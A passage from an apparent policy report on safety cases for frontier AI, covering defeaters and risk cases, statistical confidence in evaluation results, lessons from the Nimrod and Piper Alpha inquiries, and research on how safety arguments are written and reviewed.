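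The timing also affects whether AI developers can appeal to experience in other industries. Papers that recommend safety cases for AI usually mention their use in nuclear power or aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this precedent supports the recommendation only if AI developers adopt the methods those industries used. According to Ministry of Defence guidance, a military safety case starts when a project is still a concept and is meant to influence the design. A document that an AI company writes just before release may be called a safety case, but it comes too late to have that influence.

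This criticism applies to some proposals more than others. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers sketch the argument while planning a training run and keep updating it after release, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this brief discussion. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, also covers steps during development, but Feakins and colleagues find its treatment too thin. They also dislike its idea of a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. That is a fair concern, but a separate case for pretraining would at least exist before the model does. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs apply the same principle to reinforcement learning.

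### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Defenders of safety cases have tried to build the search for faults into the method. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, an approach by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first makes the positive case, keeping each step as close to strict deduction as possible. Reviewers and the developer then look for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and try to resolve them. Finally, the developer records any remaining doubts, and someone has to decide whether they are small enough to accept.

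Defeaters can attack an argument in three places, as the claim that the model cannot help novices illustrates:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, a novice in a pilot study used the model to break into a practice network.
- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence, perhaps because a software fault ended some of the tests early.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The scores may be accurate, for instance, while the puzzles bear little resemblance to a real attack.

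Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater (an objection to it) counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. A five-step checklist has no equivalent rule, because an objection to one step leaves the other four ticked.

In eliminative argumentation, an author strengthens an argument by finding reasons to doubt it and removing them. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or merely restore it. The answer probably depends on who found the doubt. An argument that survives months of searching by a determined critic has real evidence in its favour, whereas an author learns very little by raising and answering three easy objections.

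For this reason, Barrett and colleagues want the critics of a safety case to be different people from its writers. The team first attacks its own argument, then colleagues from elsewhere in the organisation attack it, and then outsiders do. The writers revise the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a court, where the defence and the prosecution are both biased but their biases partly cancel out. The comparison assumes that the two sides are fairly evenly matched, but an outside critic of an AI company usually has less time and money than the company, and can use its models only on the company's terms.

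Searching for defeaters can itself become a routine. One item on Barrett and colleagues' checklist of possible defeaters is whether the team has "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable", which any team could tick. They also propose a formula for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. It gives higher scores to defeaters that are likely to be valid, have a large effect on confidence and take little effort to resolve. In their invented example, the possibility that attacks go unnoticed for weeks scores 1.38, while evidence that managers under pressure would not follow the shutdown procedure scores only 0.85, partly because it is harder to resolve. This order is sensible if the team must resolve every defeater before release, but if the deadline comes first, the awkward question about management may be left unresolved.

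### A separate case for risk

Clymer and colleagues propose a more adversarial process, in which a third party writes a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The regulator reads it alongside the developer's safety case, ideally after several exchanges and an in-person meeting. Regulators could pay for the risk case so that it receives at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

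This deals with confirmation bias more directly than asking developers to be self-critical, because the critics succeed by finding faults. Squair (2014), an engineer who took part in the mailing list discussion, said he would have more faith in a safety case if it argued why the system was unsafe. Leveson's slides describe a review of an American missile defence system by people with no stake in it. They found so many ways it could launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these, every component worked as intended, so tests of individual components would not have revealed the problem. Barrett and colleagues cite what appears to be the same review as evidence that outsiders should challenge safety claims, and report that one participant attributed its success to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

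Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have already considered risk cases and rejected them. This is a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether risk cases would suit AI. Haddon-Cave, who proposed them in his inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, meant them to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues want a second document by a different author. The Ministry of Defence also seems to have accepted much of the criticism behind his proposal. Haddon-Cave said in December 2009 that it had agreed to 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

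The people who write a risk case are paid to find danger and may exaggerate it. Someone still has to judge between the risk case and the safety case, and Buhl and colleagues consider a capable reviewer one of the most important conditions for using safety cases well.

### How confident the network-attack argument could be

Even an honest author with a good critic has to decide how much the evidence proves. Low test scores are useful only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident, before any testing, that the model cannot help a novice, and that a harmless model would score below the pass mark 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would also score below it 60% of the time after two days of weak testing, a low score raises the reviewer's confidence only to 86%. If thorough testing reduced the 60% to 10%, the same score would raise it to 97%.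 Barrett and colleagues recommend looking at this change in confidence, because a high final figure may only reflect the reviewer's initial belief.

Now suppose the developer replaces the puzzles with a much better test, in which 300 novices each try once, with the model's help, to break into a realistic practice network. Nobody succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

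That still allows up to 10,000 successful attacks in a million attempts, though the true number could be zero. The upper limit on the success rate falls slowly as the test grows, since it is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To show that at most ten attempts in a million would succeed, the developer would need about 300,000 trials with no successes.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the success rate stays the same after release. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) question such assumptions for autonomous vehicles, because some failures are neither random nor independent and a test can miss the unusual cases that matter most for safety. The problem may be worse for AI models that the public can use. If one attacker finds and publishes a working method, thousands of others can copy it. Clymer and colleagues warn that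 users may together put far more effort into bypassing a model's safeguards than its testers did.

The second calculation estimates confidence in the whole argument. The network-attack case has five parts that could each be wrong: the study that identified the easiest attack, and subclaims B, C, D and E. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each part and the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and it would be lower if the argument had more such parts.

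| Independent claims | Confidence in the whole if each is held at 95% | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.9% |

Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for their seven-day shutdown claim, which has seven components, and got the 99.3% in the table. They think such confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the seven, and the shutdown claim is only a fragment of a full safety case. With less optimistic figures of 60% to 90% for each component, overall confidence was about 17%.

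These results depend heavily on how the claims are related. Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, so five doubts of 5% each leave 75% confidence. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this method too, but 75% is the lowest possible figure however the claims are related. If all five claims would fail for the same reason, such as a careless evaluation team, confidence in the whole stays at 95%. The reviewer therefore knows only that the answer is between 75% and 95%. The stages of the shutdown in Barrett and colleagues' fragment probably do share causes of failure, because the same staff and budget may support all of them.

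The sum also treats every claim as necessary. The model could be harmless even if part of the argument is wrong, so a confidence of 77% does not mean a 23% chance of disaster. It also penalises thorough authors, because each extra claim that is at all uncertain lowers the total. An author could raise the figure by combining several claims into one vague claim. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by adjusting the numbers by hand, but the adjustments are subjective and make the result harder for others to reproduce. Two separate lines of argument for the same conclusion could raise confidence, provided they would not fail for the same reason.

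The hardest part is finding the individual probabilities, many of which concern future events. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small OpenAI model for estimates, repeating the question until the copies roughly agreed. The resulting estimates were a 66% probability that evaluators under pressure would choose biased tasks and a 67% probability that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down. Repeating the procedure gave similar answers, but copies of one model can easily share the same mistake, so this consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. The method's forecasts were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus on questions that Barrett and colleagues selected, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the method works for questions about AI safety.

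Novel attacks raise a further difficulty because the developer cannot test for an attack that nobody has thought of. It therefore promises to watch for new attacks after release. The developer must then assess the risk from any remaining doubt about this monitoring, which again requires estimating the harm from unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, meaning the ability to withstand unforeseen harm.

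In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence, and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute figures from their method, Assurance 2.0, mean little, and that the method is better for comparing arguments or finding the weakest claim. A company that put "95% confident" on a safety case would be claiming more precision than anyone can yet justify.

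### What an argument needs in order to do more than a checklist

In theory, an argument improves on a checklist only if it can fail. Someone has to set the acceptable level of risk before the results are known, or the developer can adjust the standard to fit the model. The evidence also has to be something that would probably look different if the model were dangerous.

Work on the safety case has to begin while the developer can still change the design, and the release decision has to wait until the argument is complete. Someone who does not benefit from release then needs enough access and time to look for errors in the argument and hazards it omits. Its authors have to answer the objections, and a reviewer with the power to refuse release has to decide whether the answers are good enough. The developer does not have to give numerical confidence levels, but should at least identify which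 claims are least certain and what would follow if they were false.

A regulator can write some of these conditions into a rule, such as a risk limit, a deadline for the first draft and a reply to every objection. It is much harder to require a perceptive critic or a reviewer willing to stop a profitable release, and a developer could appoint a timid critic and still comply. A list of required steps depends less on these people's judgement, so where good critics and reviewers are unavailable, a few specific rules may give more protection than a safety case.

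## Accident inquiries and regulators' experience in other industries

Several British industries have worked with compulsory safety cases for decades. In one notorious failure, a Nimrod military aircraft exploded in flight eighteen months after engineers had finished the fleet's safety case. Most of the oil industry came to support the reform that followed the destruction of Piper Alpha, a platform that had operated under detailed safety rules.

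### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Soon afterwards the crew received fire and smoke warnings almost simultaneously. They turned towards Kandahar airfield and carried out their emergency drills, but six minutes after the first fire warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013) writes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because it started in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

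The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a bay containing a duct that carried very hot air. The duct dated from about 1969, and British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, thinks it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft broke, and that the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed.

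The Defence Secretary asked Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to examine the wider causes. He set out his findings in the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which devotes several chapters to the aircraft's safety case.

### Who wrote and who checked the Nimrod safety case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. By then Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years. Work on their safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to an extract from the Nimrod review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

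The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises all three organisations that shared the work. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It had neither closed nor classified hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

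The customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, put a relatively junior person in charge without proper supervision, failed to read BAE's reports carefully and signed off the work. The team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated one of them, H73, as "Tolerable". The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

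On paper, the arrangement had much of what advocates of safety cases ask for. The people who wrote the safety case knew the design, the customer could reject their work, and an outside adviser was there to question it. The method had even identified the fire hazard, but nobody on the Nimrod team insisted on finishing the analysis. A crude checklist item, such as "no hazard remains open", might have done more good than a sophisticated argument, if somebody had checked it honestly.

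The document also contained plain errors about the aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority describes in its manual.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone. | The zone had neither. |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight. |
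| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts had none. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had about one a fortnight by 2006. |

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these statements. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. The false statement about fire suppression probably did extra harm, because a reader who believed it had less reason to ask how a fire might start.

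Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for three decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. A hot-air duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 had given them a warning. The ministry was also trying to cut its support costs by 20% in five years. A former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that people who wanted to get ahead had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to concentrate on their budgets.

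Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Any inquiry has the benefit of hindsight, but his conclusion is more convincing than most such judgements because BAE had already listed the fatal hazard, as H73. It is less certain that a better team would have worked out where the fuel would come from. The original team had missed the overflow valve just ahead of the bay, although crews had previously seen fuel escape from it during refuelling.

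### What changed after the Nimrod inquiry

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them rather than outsource the work to industry, with front-line crews and mechanics playing a major part. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand. The existing definition required a compelling case that a system was safe, and he proposed the more modest aim of "reasonable confirmation" that its operators had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable.

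The government acted quickly on Haddon-Cave's proposal for an independent regulator. The Defence Secretary told the House of Commons about plans for a military aviation authority in December 2009 (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009), and the authority started work in April 2010 (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). It still uses the term "safety case" and asks for a "compelling" one.

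A decade after the crash, people were still making some of the same mistakes in safety cases, despite the inquiry and a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. The Authority found that safety cases were too often just evidence, with nothing connecting it to a claim about safety. Its auditors also found that people did not properly understand how to develop a safety case, especially while the military was still buying an aircraft. An October 2016 report on research the Authority commissioned recommended that safety cases contain an argument and influence what the military buys.

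Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, heard of similar trouble on the railways when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. In evidence that Haddon-Cave quotes, a senior railway inspector called the use of consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave drew on Cullen's report, so the two inquiries are not fully independent, but their witnesses worked in different industries under different regulators. Cullen also heard from executives who had let employees help write the safety case and were surprised by how valuable their help was.

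### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations

Cullen had earlier investigated the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 gas condensate leaked on the North Sea platform after workers restarted a pump that had been under maintenance. The explosions and fire killed 167 people.

At the time, inspectors enforced the same safety rules on every offshore installation, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) explains. According to Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, these rules encouraged a "compliance mentality" because a company that had met them had little incentive to study the particular risks of its own platform. In 1980, a government committee had considered whether the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, should take over from the Department of Energy, but it recommended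 leaving the department in charge. Cullen concluded that the department's narrow, rule-based approach had held back offshore safety by "many years", The Independent reported.

He made 106 recommendations, mainly that each operator should assess its installation comprehensively and present the results to the regulator as a safety case. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the safety case had to include the company's management of safety, its controls on major hazards and a temporary refuge for the crew. The government accepted his conclusions and made HSE responsible for regulating offshore safety.

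The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 took effect in May 1993. After 30 November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case. An operator could also face prosecution for failing to follow the procedures described in its safety case. California's SB 53 similarly requires an AI developer to follow its own published framework, but it does not require the state to accept the framework first.

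When HSE's inspectors found a problem they could not settle informally, they sent the company a written "issue note". HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by the end of March 1995 they had sent 13 notes on problems that the company had to resolve before acceptance and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of notes, almost 45% concerned engineering and another 40% the analysis of hazards and risks. Companies responded by installing or modifying equipment, improving the fire protection of escape routes and repeating some risk assessments more rigorously. The safety cases were therefore more than paperwork, at least where the reviewers' objections led to changes on the platform.

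Companies had resolved most of these problems to HSE's satisfaction by the end of March 1995. HSE thought its reviews might have at least as much effect indirectly, because a company that expected inspectors to probe its safety case had a strong reason to assess its risks thoroughly and propose improvements itself. Counting refusals would be a poor way to judge a future AI regulator, because a regulator that can credibly threaten to refuse safety cases may rarely have to.

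The new regime had faults too. Some companies submitted the safety case for a new platform too late for HSE to have much influence on the design. Managers complained about bureaucracy, and one objected to writing separate documents for installations with identical designs. HSE estimated that the industry would spend between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995. Companies often lacked the expertise for the numerical risk calculations and hired contractors to do them, which left part of the thinking to outsiders, as on the Nimrod.

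### Whether offshore work became safer

HSE tried to measure the effect by comparing the estimated risk on 13 installations before and after the improvements planned in their safety cases. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. This is the most favourable figure for the regime, but the numbers came from documents that companies had written to win acceptance, and the lower figure assumed that they would complete the planned work. HSE chose safety cases that contained enough numerical data, so the sample was not random. Three old platforms with a great deal to fix accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE itself thought that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause.

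Researchers at Aberdeen University surveyed the industry for HSE. Managers at 21 companies generally supported the regulations and said the regulations had focused attention on the most important risks. Nine of the companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave the main credit to Cullen's report, published two years before the regulations.

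Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said compulsory safety cases made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. Their confidence is weak evidence about the risks themselves, since the people responsible for the Nimrod were also confident. Almost a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it.

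Woolfson disputed that attitudes had changed. He argued in the 1990s that the government's campaign against red tape was preventing the new safety culture from taking hold. If he was right, a regime based on judgement may be especially vulnerable to political pressure, because a regulator can become more lenient without changing any rule.

Acheampong and colleagues later examined leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to fires and explosions. They modelled the number of leaks per installation from 1995 to 2011, allowing for type, age, location and water depth. Leaks fell by 3.2% a year on average, or about 40% over the period. The researchers think this reflects the commitment of companies and the regulator to the principles behind safety cases.

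The result is fragile, however. Adding the oil price to the model shrinks the estimated fall to 0.8% a year, which is not statistically significant. Oil prices rose over much of the same period, so the model cannot easily separate the two trends. The timing also fits the regulations poorly. In the year-by-year estimates, the leak rate stayed close to its 1995 level until 2004, then dropped to about 40% below it by 2008. The 2011 figure is nearly five times the 1995 level, an outlier so large that the data for that year may be faulty. Old platforms take time to modify, so a delay of a decade is possible, but many other things could have caused a drop that came so late.

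### The missing comparison group

Nobody knows how many accidents the offshore regulations prevented. Every installation in British waters came under them within two and a half years, leaving no similar platforms under the old rules for comparison. Acheampong and colleagues start their analysis in 1995, so they cannot compare leaks before and after the change. Even that comparison would have been unreliable, because a disaster prompts companies to make improvements regardless of what the law requires. Operators modified their platforms after Piper Alpha but before the new regulations existed, and HSE suspected that they made some of these changes in anticipation of the regulations.

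Major disasters are also too rare for their number to show whether safety cases work. Suppose that, without safety cases, the British offshore industry would suffer a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha once every 25 years on average. If safety cases had no effect, there would still be a 37% chance of going 25 years without such a disaster. That chance would fall to 5% only over about 75 years, and by then the industry's technology and workforce would have changed completely. Researchers therefore count leaks instead, although fewer leaks do not guarantee a proportionate fall in disasters.

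American offshore rules were still largely prescriptive when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The disaster led to calls to replace them with something closer to the British system, as Paterson recounts in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*. But a simple comparison of the two countries' accident rates would not isolate the effect of regulation, because their offshore industries differ in many other ways. For example, research that Acheampong and colleagues cite found that reported incidents in the Gulf were more common in deepwater production, so the comparison would partly reflect differences in where companies drill.

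The American argument for reform also relied heavily on one accident, Deepwater Horizon. If that accident discredits prescriptive rules, the loss of the Nimrod should discredit safety cases by the same reasoning. Britain's offshore regime has also had serious incidents, including a major gas leak on the Elgin-Franklin field. An accident shows that a system of regulation can fail, but not how often it fails or whether a different system would have done better.

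Inquiries are similarly limited because governments set them up after accidents, so safety cases that worked receive much less scrutiny than those that failed. The Nimrod and Ladbroke Grove inquiries are good evidence of how safety cases go wrong. The people who wrote the safety cases lacked practical knowledge, operators were not involved, and auditors focused on the paperwork. HSE's records from the 1990s complement the inquiries because they describe ordinary reviews that did not follow an accident. They show that persistent technical questions led companies to change their platforms.

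A government could get better evidence by phasing in a requirement and choosing at random who must comply first. Offshore, where there are hundreds of installations, such a trial might at least have detected a difference in leaks. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, which would be too few for a similar trial.

### High-rise buildings

Feakins and colleagues mention high-rise buildings as one of the newer uses of safety cases. England began requiring them for these buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, whoever is responsible for an occupied residential tower must produce a safety case report. The Building Safety Regulator examines the report when deciding whether to certify that the building's managers are meeting their duties, and it can refuse.

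This power is weaker than HSE's power over an offshore platform, because people already live in the building. A refusal can lead to repairs or changes in management, but the regulator cannot have the building redesigned, and emptying a tower would itself cause hardship. It is easier to hold back a new AI model before release than to withdraw it once millions of people rely on it. An AI regulator that reviewed safety cases only after release would face much the same limits as the building regulator.

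A few years of data cannot show whether this regime saves lives, because fatal fires on the scale of Grenfell are even rarer than offshore disasters. Early figures on how many reports the regulator accepts would mainly reflect its speed and strictness.

### How frontier AI differs

Offshore engineers already knew most of the hazards that could kill a platform's crew. They also had records, including those of 4,294 oil and gas leaks between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major. Even so, HSE questioned some of the models and data that companies used, for example on the risk of a ship hitting a platform. AI developers have to estimate the probability of catastrophes that have never happened. Unlike engineers dealing with gas leaks, they also have to account for attackers who will look for gaps in the safety case so they can misuse a model.

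The standards were also more settled offshore. British law had long required employers to reduce risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and engineers had experience applying that test. Gaps remained, and HSE noted a lack of meaningful performance standards for detecting fire and gas. But an operator could not simply decide for itself what risk was acceptable, as most frontier AI developers now do.

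It also helps if everyone knows how people will use the system. In commercial aviation, manufacturers, maintenance firms and airlines each make their own safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines operate in a stable and well-understood setting, while military aircraft do not. The setting of a general-purpose AI model is even less stable and well understood than that of a military aircraft, because customers continually find new uses for the model.

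A strong regulator may be the hardest of these conditions to reproduce. HSE had specialists who could challenge an operator's engineering, and the law let them prevent the platform from operating. The AI Security Institute has technical staff but no such power. That power would not be enough unless its staff also had the time and access to study each argument closely. QinetiQ had technical expertise, but its representatives approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. HSE also repeatedly found that weak safety cases treated software poorly, which suggests that software needs particular attention.

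Finally, offshore platforms and aircraft change more slowly than frontier models. The three modifications that Haddon-Cave blamed for the Nimrod fire were about ten years apart. Under the original offshore regime, operators resubmitted their safety cases every three years, and HSE had two and a half years to work through the first round. A frontier model may be obsolete before a review that long is over, and its developer may change its safeguards several times during the review. Regulators could review a developer's general methods in advance and then concentrate on what is new in each model, but they would have to check that the old arguments still applied. The Nimrod's engineers had decades to learn about their aircraft and still mistook a long run without a disaster for proof that it was safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake after only a few successful releases.

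## Studies of how safety arguments are written, templated and reviewed

Inquiries mostly examine safety cases that preceded an accident. Researchers have also counted faults in the reasoning of safety cases, interviewed the people who write and assess them and, more recently, had language models draft or criticise them. Most of these studies are small, and they measure the quality of an argument or a review, not the safety of the system.

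### Faulty reasoning in published safety cases

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in three published safety cases. These covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a proposed store for radioactive waste in Switzerland, and a single air traffic system for European airspace. The researchers chose them from eight cases because readers without specialist knowledge could follow them. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

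| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed list | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 9 pages of GSN diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste store | 22 pages of bulleted text | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| European air traffic | 2 pages of GSN diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

In two-thirds of the faults in the aircraft separation case, the evidence had no bearing on the claim. For example, its authors claimed to have direct evidence that the training for flight crews was well designed, but three of the four supporting statements were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. In the air traffic case, both reviewers noticed that the authors had argued the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a neighbouring region.

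The reviewers agreed on little else. The count for the aircraft separation case overstates their disagreement, because 15 of its 29 faults were the same bad inference repeated, and reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. But counting that inference only once still leaves about 15 different faults, of which at most two were found by both reviewers.

Such a small overlap suggests that both reviewers missed other faults. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the sizes of two separate catches and the number of animals that appear in both. The same calculation for the air traffic case gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or about 20 faults, so the two reviewers together probably missed around six. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it assumes that all the faults were equally easy to see. If some were hard for anyone to see, the true number is higher. A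 regulator that relies on one reader per safety case will probably miss many faults.

The reviewers expected to find fallacies, and two of the three safety cases were preliminary. They judged only the form of the arguments, so the faults do not show that any of the plans was dangerous. Both reviewers found the waste store case the most convincing, and it was the only one they read as ordinary text. Three cases are too few to show that diagrams weakened the other arguments, but they give no reason to think that presenting an argument as a diagram makes it valid.

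Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check against. They left out fallacies about refuting someone else's argument, because safety cases seldom contain refutations. Evidently, people writing safety cases in 2006 rarely wrote down objections to their own claims.

### What practitioners report

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine people who develop, study or certify such systems. (A safety case is an assurance case about safety; other assurance cases concern security or reliability.) Seven valued safety cases as a way for developers and assessors to communicate. Three, including both software developers, said writing one made the team think more rigorously about safety. One safety analyst said people notice their unsupported assumptions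 when they try to write the argument down.

The participants' biggest difficulty was finding their way around large safety cases, followed by keeping them up to date as the software changed. Some worried that a manufacturer free to design its own argument could leave out part of the safety problem. Seven participants recommended starting the safety case early and updating it often. Cheng and colleagues say this advice appears repeatedly in the literature but few organisations follow it.

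Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, whom they knew personally or found through software safety events, and nine took part. These participants probably like safety cases more than most engineers do. The study did not compare projects that used safety cases with projects that did not.

### Confidence scores and false assurance

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published methods for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. Such calculations might help reviewers agree more often. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each method's own example where they could, then changed it slightly to see whether the answer remained plausible. For nine methods, they found a case where it did not. They could not test the other three this way because those methods had no example they could adapt.

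A common fault was that a method could hide missing or contrary evidence. One of the twelve methods scores a claim by taking a weighted average of the scores for whatever supports it. If a system has 21 equally weighted hazards, and the developer scores 5 out of 5 for controlling 20 of them and 1 for the last, the average is 4.8 even though one hazard is barely controlled. A single hazard of this kind was enough to cause the loss of the Nimrod aircraft.

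Only two of the twelve methods had been tried on people. In an experiment with one of them, 31 master's students in three groups judged the strength of sample arguments on a five-point scale. When students judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The method's answers differed from theirs by 0.7 to 1.1 points, which is nearly as close. This is encouraging, but the method's inventors used the students' answers both to set it up and to test it, and the students could all have been wrong.

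For the other method, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and filled in a questionnaire. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. These answers show how the experts received the presentation, but not whether the method improves accuracy. Graydon and Holloway point out that survey respondents often give the answer they think the researchers want, and that the experts had no data from which to judge accuracy.

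Safety work itself can also create false confidence. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that reassure people without justification. They identify it in historical cases, which illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. The two-day test in the network-attack example would qualify, because a dangerous model might also have scored badly on it. A developer could cite that test in a safety case that has no formal errors.

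### How the cyber inability template reaches its conclusion

Researchers have so far published safety case templates and sketches for frontier AI more readily than they have tested them. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute also write "sketches", best guesses at the argument for one particular system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

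The template by Goemans and colleagues, who come from GovAI and the AI Security Institute, is the most detailed for cyber risk. The network-attack example used a shortened version and read it from the top claim downwards. In the full version, a developer gets from a test score to a decision about release in six steps, each of which depends on a condition:

1. The model scored below the pass mark on both sets of puzzles. If the testers made no serious mistakes and brought out its full ability, it cannot reach the mark in that type of test.
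2. If the types of test cover the ways an attacker would use the model, it cannot reach the mark in practice.
3. If the puzzles and pass marks are a fair stand-in for a real attack, the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure.
4. If that is one of the easiest ways to cause serious harm, the model poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack.
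5. If the developer can deal with novel attacks in time, the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
6. If the model is also acceptable on other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and these risks are still acceptable when added together, the model is safe to release.

Goemans and colleagues attach a "side-claim" to each step, stating the condition that the step depends on, and this is the template's main strength. A company that says its model is safe because it failed a set of hacking puzzles relies on all six conditions without stating any of them.

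Goemans and colleagues leave the last step outside the template's scope, and the other steps have weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge. It is hard to show that the puzzles are a fair test, because a model's skills may combine. A model with moderate scores at finding flaws and at exploiting them could do better at a complete attack than either score suggests. As extra evidence, they propose testing whether people can predict the model's performance under untested conditions. If people cannot, the puzzle scores are weak evidence about attacks outside the laboratory.

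Bringing out the model's full ability is also harder than it looks. A government might train the model further on a private collection of software flaws that the testers have never seen, and rival developers have reasons to keep their best techniques secret. Goemans and colleagues propose setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for abilities the tests miss. In the network-attack example, nothing suggests that the two staff members who chose the mark of 15 left such a margin.

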